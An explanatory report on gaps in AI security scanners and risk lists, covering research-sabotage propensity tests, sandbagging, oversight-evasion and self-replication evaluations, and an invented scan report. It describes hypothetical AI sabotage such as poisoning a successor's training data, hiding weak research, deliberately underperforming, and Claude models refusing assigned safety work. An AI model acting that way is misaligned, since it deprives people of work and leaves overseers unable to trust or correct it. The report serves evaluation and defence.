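Testing a model's propensity for sabotage requires giving it no instructions to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute had four models from 2025 do safety research as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work and explained why. An open refusal can delay a safety project, but it isn't sabotage, because the researchers know about it and can reassign the work. Both models could also distinguish a test from real use when the institute asked them to, which makes their good behaviour in the simulation weaker evidence.

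Anthropic brings such results together in sabotage risk reports. In the first, from October 2025, it argued that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The argument in these reports depends on the company's monitoring and security as well as on tests, and a customer who scans the finished model can't check the monitoring or security.

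### Why poisoning entries do not cover sabotage

OWASP's Data and Model Poisoning entry could be read as covering some AI research sabotage. If a model helping to train its successor slipped corrupted examples into the training data, the successor would have the kind of flaw the entry describes, and OWASP's short definition mentions manipulated data but not who manipulated it. The Supply Chain entry could apply similarly if the model damaged a shared software package.

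A poisoning test might catch this case by finding the corrupted data or the resulting flaw in the successor. But it would test the successor, while an evaluator needs to know whether the first model is inclined to commit sabotage. The usual defences also fit this case poorly because they check whether data and components come from a trusted source, and here the saboteur is the trusted source, working with valid credentials on a task its developer assigned.

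Much research sabotage would not alter the data or the software. A model could omit a promising experiment from its recommendations, or report a weak result as a strong one. OWASP's agentic entries on poisoned components and poisoned memory also don't cover this kind of sabotage. As described in Sotiropoulos's slides, they concern attackers who plant false or malicious material for an agent to use.

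Rogue Agents comes closer to covering AI research sabotage, since an agent that concealed its bad research would fit the entry's description of misalignment and concealment. But a tester could cover the whole entry without assigning any AI research, just as a tester could cover Prompt Injection without mentioning weapons. The "sabotage" aspect in Huang and colleagues' framework doesn't cover research sabotage either, because it refers to interference with the mechanisms that control a model.

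### Measuring dangerous acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a sustained doubling of the rate of AI progress. In September 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this had not happened. The test is unusual because it applies to the pace of research at a whole company, which can't be determined from model responses.

Even a large improvement on one research task may have a modest effect overall. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 5 = 0.68 of its former time, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time, the speed-up would still be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. To double the project's speed, AI would also have to speed up other parts of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which a coding benchmark doesn't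 measure.

The threshold also includes progress that Anthropic expects from future models, which no test of a released model can reveal. Sabotage can distort the measurement too, because a model that deliberately underperformed at research would appear less likely to accelerate AI progress than it really was.

No entry in the OWASP lists, ATLAS or Cisco's taxonomy covers the danger of a model accelerating AI research, or research sabotage by the model itself. Acceleration doesn't fit naturally in a security list because the application hasn't failed, nobody has attacked it, and its owner is probably pleased with the results.

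| Source of the tests | Verdict for AI research sabotage | Verdict for dangerous acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Absent. Poisoning and supply-chain entries concern harm done to a model or application, and ASI10 doesn't call for research tasks. | Absent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Absent. An adversary corrupts the AI system, while the research it does has no entry. | Absent |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco) | Same word but a different risk. The Sabotage objective describes an attacker who corrupts the system. | Absent |
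| Scanner tests | Absent. None of the tools gives a model research to do and then checks whether it has secretly spoiled the work. | Absent |

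## State what a scan covers and choose the missing evaluations

Most board members will never read a crosswalk. They are more likely to see one line from the top of a scan report, so the coverage verdicts help them only if someone rewrites that line to state what the scan covers.

In this invented example, a company runs a support assistant on its website that can look up orders and issue refunds. The assistant uses a model that the company rents from a frontier developer. The security team scans the assistant, and the report begins, "Full OWASP coverage. 98.5% of tests passed."

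### From the headline to a coverage statement

The scan log supports a much narrower claim:

- "OWASP" means the 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, although OWASP had already replaced it with the 2026 edition. The team did not use the agentic list, even though an assistant that issues refunds is an agent.
- "Full" means that each of the ten entries had at least one prompt. Of the 3,100 distinct prompts, 2,480 (80%) were for Prompt Injection and six were for Unbounded Consumption.
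- "Tests passed" refers to replies. The scanner collected two replies to each prompt, and its detector marked 93 of the 6,200 as failures. On the vendor's own labelled examples, the detector found only 75% of real failures. If it did equally well here and raised no false alarms, there were about 93 / 0.75 = 124 failures, and the true pass rate was 98.0%.
- The headline doesn't describe the system. The team tested the assistant with its content filters on and its refund tool disconnected, so no prompt could have triggered a refund.

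The team also ran only the probes with an OWASP tag, and none of those prompts dealt with any of the frontier risk domains. An accurate statement would read:

> On 5 October 2026 the security team scanned version 4.2 of the support assistant, with its content filters on and its refund tool disconnected. The results do not apply to the model without the filters, to the assistant with its refund tool connected, or to later versions. The team used 3,100 distinct prompts under the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from 2,480 for Prompt Injection to six for Unbounded Consumption. The detector marked 93 of 6,200 replies as failures, but the true number may be higher because the detector missed one real failure in four in the vendor's tests. The scan did not test whether the model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, attack other people's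 computers, or manipulate the public. It also did not test whether the model could speed up AI research dangerously, or whether it would copy itself, escape human control or sabotage AI research. In this report, "security" means the security of the assistant, "Excessive Agency" concerns its permissions, and "Misinformation" concerns its factual mistakes.

The statement lists the gaps first because some readers will stop after the first paragraph. A risk judged "absent" is named and listed as untested. For "same word but a different risk", the statement also explains what the misleading word means in the report. For "partly covered", it should name the part that the scan tested. If the team had run a malware probe, the statement could say that the scan checked whether the assistant refuses to write malware but did not measure the assistant's ability to attack a network.

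Many vendors publish no error rate for their detectors. In that case, the team should either list the error rate as unknown in the statement or estimate it by reading a random sample of the replies that the detector passed.

The first paragraph only reports missing evidence, though a sales team may object that customers will take it as a warning about the product. The company can add whatever evidence it has from other sources.

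### Which evaluation fits which gap

No single kind of evaluation fills all of these gaps. The table lists the most useful evidence for each domain and what a deploying company can do if it can't produce that evidence itself.

| Risk domain | Evidence needed | Who can run it | Access needed | What a deploying company can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert red-teaming and an uplift trial | Developers, government institutes, specialist laboratories | The model with its refusals reduced; for a trial, volunteers and a safe laboratory | Ask for the developer's results, and test its own filters |
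| Cyberattack | An agent task suite that includes a whole practice network | Developers, government institutes, some security firms | The model with its cyber safeguards reduced, plus hacking tools on an isolated network | Run public tasks as a lower bound, and restrict the agent's network access |
| Manipulation | A persuasion experiment with human participants | Developers, universities, government institutes | Ordinary access may be enough, plus participants and ethical approval | Limit mass messaging, and watch for coordinated accounts |
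| Self-replication | An agent task suite | Developers, government institutes | Test accounts, isolated machines and stand-in model weights | Stop the agent from renting machines or opening accounts |
| Loss of control | Propensity tests without an attack, some of them long | Developers, government institutes, research non-profits | Realistic tools, full activity logs and, ideally, the model's reasoning | Run such tests on a copy of its own product, and practise shutting it down |
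| AI research sabotage | An agent task suite, a propensity test and the developer's safety report | Developers, with outside reviewers | Internal code, research tasks and monitoring records | Read the safety report, and independently check any AI research that the model does |
| Dangerous acceleration | The developer's safety report | Developers, with outside reviewers | Records of research progress across the whole company | Ask for the developer's latest published decision |

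The access column shows why a larger security budget would not solve the problem. Evaluators need a version of the model that refuses less than the one customers get, and developers have good reasons not to give that version to every customer.

Uplift trials are also too large for most companies. If 5% of novices finish a laboratory task without a model and 10% finish it with one, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The February 2026 trial had 153 people in total.

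Government institutes do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology when it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's mission is to inform governments, so a company that sells a refund assistant shouldn't expect it to test the product on request, but the company can read what AISI publishes about the underlying model.

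For most deploying companies, then, the developer's safety report is the main source. Before relying on one, the company should check:

- whether the report covers the exact model version that the product uses
- whether the evaluators had reduced the safeguards
- which capability threshold the developer applied, and whether outsiders reviewed the decision
- which risk domains the developer's framework leaves out

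The last check matters most with smaller developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, at 25% for coverage of known risks. Naver's framework outlines loss of control and biological and chemical risks, but not nuclear or radiological weapons, manipulation, or AI research and development.

A developer's report is also much weaker evidence for a model that someone has since modified. If a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, the fine-tuning may weaken the refusals that the developer tested, and the developer's monitoring no longer applies. The company has all the access it needs for further tests, but also more responsibility for running them.

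### Public tests that a company can run

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, was still actively maintaining Inspect Evals, a free library of evaluations, in late 2026. According to the package's page, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), version 0.30.0 came out on 23 November. The library began in 2024 with contributions from UK AISI and others. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers' funding request, lists METR, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI among the users. The maintainers argue that the alternative to the library would be unmaintained research code scattered across separate projects.

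The table shows some of the tests in UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue that included the library's tests in June 2026.

| Risk domain | Tests | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | WMDP, FORTRESS | Hazardous knowledge, through multiple-choice questions; resistance to 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety |
| Cyberattack | Cybench, CVEBench | Skill at 39 competition challenges; ability to exploit real flaws in web applications |
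| Manipulation | APE, Make Me Pay | Willingness to attempt persuasion on harmful and other topics; whether one model can talk another into donating money |
| Self-replication | Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks | Ability to do ten component tasks, such as installing a model or using a digital wallet |
| Loss of control | Google DeepMind's stealth tasks, Agentic Misalignment | Ability to get around oversight; behaviour when a fictional company plans to replace the model |
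| AI research | MLE-bench, PaperBench | Skill at machine-learning competitions; ability to replicate 20 research papers |

These tests come much closer to the frontier domains than most scanner probes do, but none can determine whether a model has reached a threshold. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not nuclear or radiological weapons, and the WMDP paper describes it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Make Me Pay uses a second model as the victim, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The two research tests measure how well a model does research, not whether it would secretly do the work badly.

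A test can become too easy even if its code is maintained. Google DeepMind published the self-proliferation tasks in 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. A high score on an old public test may therefore reveal little about how far a current model's abilities exceed what the test measures.

Here too, a test can cover less than its label suggests. The catalogue describes AgentThreatBench as an evaluation against the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but it covers only three scenarios: memory poisoning, autonomy hijacking and data exfiltration. A company that ran it and claimed full coverage of the ten entries would repeat the mistake in the invented scan report.

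The library also has a register of evaluations that other people maintain. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* calls the quality checks on these submissions "fairly minimal", so a listing there does not prove that a test is valid.

The hardware is affordable. The maintainers recommend about 100 GB of free disk space, and the most demanding tests need up to 32 GB of memory. Containing an agent during a cyber test is harder. The UK AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and on 1 October 2026 it described recent security changes to its evaluations. A company should at least use an isolated machine with no real credentials on it, since even a specialist government body has had this problem. It should also tell the developer beforehand, because hundreds of weapons prompts from one account will look like misuse.

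### Should security lists include catastrophic risks?

Most companies already use security lists, so one remedy is to add the missing risks to them. IAPS argued for this in an early proposal, dated October 2023 and circulated as a preprint from August 2024.

IAPS distinguishes "effect on model" attacks, which manipulate an AI system (for example, by getting past its guardrails), from "effect on world" attacks, which use an AI system to harm someone else. At the time, the closest match in ATLAS for the second kind was the technique System Misuse for External Effect, which IAPS thought might be too general for frontier safety. IAPS wanted MITRE or an industry body to build a detailed catalogue of "effect on world" attacks, with evidence from incidents and research. Under offensive cyber campaigns, for instance, it could list mass spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for particular targets),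 code that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and agents that find and exploit flaws.

This plan is attractive because security teams already know the format. IAPS cites a 2020 survey of 325 medium-sized and large enterprises, in which 81% used ATT&CK, the parent catalogue of ATLAS. However, only 57% found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools. IAPS suspects that many teams couldn't connect the catalogue's techniques to the products they used. A wider ATLAS would probably have the same problem, since a team that learns about a biological attack technique may not own any product that could stop it.

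Later proposals widen the lists for other reasons. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers combine the two kinds of threat, for example by using one prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal training data. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* criticises ATLAS for largely excluding failures that involve no attacker, such as unintended model behaviour. It considers these failures a larger operational risk in many cases. But it still measures harm as business losses, so it would expand the causes covered more than the victims.

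MITRE's recent work is closer to the "effect on model" half of the IAPS plan. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes new software for rehearsing attacks, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

Other researchers want to keep safety and security apart. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as preventing unintentional failures and security as defending AI systems against deliberate attacks, and argues that the two need different methods. This division makes sense for misaligned models and data theft, but it works less well for biological misuse, where someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm rather than attacking the system itself. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the same paper discusses, counts such misuse as a safety problem.

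The more practical argument for separation is that a heading in a scanner report creates pressure to put a number under it, and the easiest way to produce one is to run a handful of refusal prompts. A board that sees "Biological weapons: 100% passed" is worse informed than a board that sees no such line. Most application owners also couldn't do much with a valid result. In Cisco's own research, which Chang and colleagues cite, only 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats, including ones that security teams already know.

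Supporters of wider lists can reply that leaving a risk off the list also misleads people. The board in the invented example saw "full OWASP coverage" and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. An entry marked "not tested" would have shown the gap. Application owners can also respond to such a gap by choosing another supplier, removing an agent's permissions, or asking the developer for evidence.

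The best counterargument is that an entry marked "not tested" won't stay that way for long, because customers will ask for a result and some vendor will supply one whether or not a valid test exists. IAPS itself also warns that a public catalogue of harmful techniques could help attackers, and suggests limiting access. But a restricted catalogue would be much less useful to the ordinary security teams that a wider catalogue is supposed to reach.

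Much of the disagreement comes from treating a list of risks as a list of tests. IAPS asked for a catalogue of techniques and defences, not a new line in a scan report, and it recommended that developers start instead with a list of safety activities based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The catalogue could even have included some risks from the model itself, because IAPS counted goal-directed AI systems as possible adversaries. It is probably better to add catastrophic risks to the lists, so that readers can see the gap, but to give a scanner a heading for one only when it has a valid test. Vendors would still be tempted to add headings before they have valid tests, so buyers need to be able to recognise a bad extension.

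### Signs of a bad extension

The easiest check for a buyer is to compare the logs from before and after an update and look for old prompts under new labels. If the prompts under a new "cyberattack" heading used to appear under "illegal content", the scan has not gained any coverage.

A pass mark that isn't tied to a level of harm is another bad sign. *CORTEX* (2025) reports a criticism by Hamon and colleagues that ATLAS has no way to rank risks or weight them by impact. IAPS considers this lack of priorities deliberate, because they depend on each organisation's circumstances. Either way, if a scanner awards a pass for "ATLAS risk", the vendor must have chosen the pass mark. A buyer should ask what score would count as a failure and what harm becomes likely at that score, because a cutoff such as "below 90%" doesn't answer the second question.

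A single score that combines unlike risks is harder to interpret than a separate score for each. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, including who causes it and whether they intend it. It classifies CBRN risk as intentional harm by competent humans. Loss of control can begin with the model itself, so evidence about one of these risks may be irrelevant to the other.

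Even one domain can cover risks too different for a single score. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform for AI agents, has nine categories under CBRN security. They include biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, but also attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of CBRN threats to intimidate a population. These categories widen coverage and have their own definitions, but the definitions set no minimum severity. An average of the nine would also combine results for building a weapon with results for threatening to use one. A buyer would need a separate result for each category, along with the tasks used to produce it.

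Averages can also mix scores where higher means more risk with scores where higher means less. Suppose model A answers 40% of hazardous-knowledge questions correctly and refuses 90% of weapons prompts, while model B answers 90% correctly and refuses 40%. A tool that averages the raw scores gives both models 65%, although model B's results indicate more risk on both tests.
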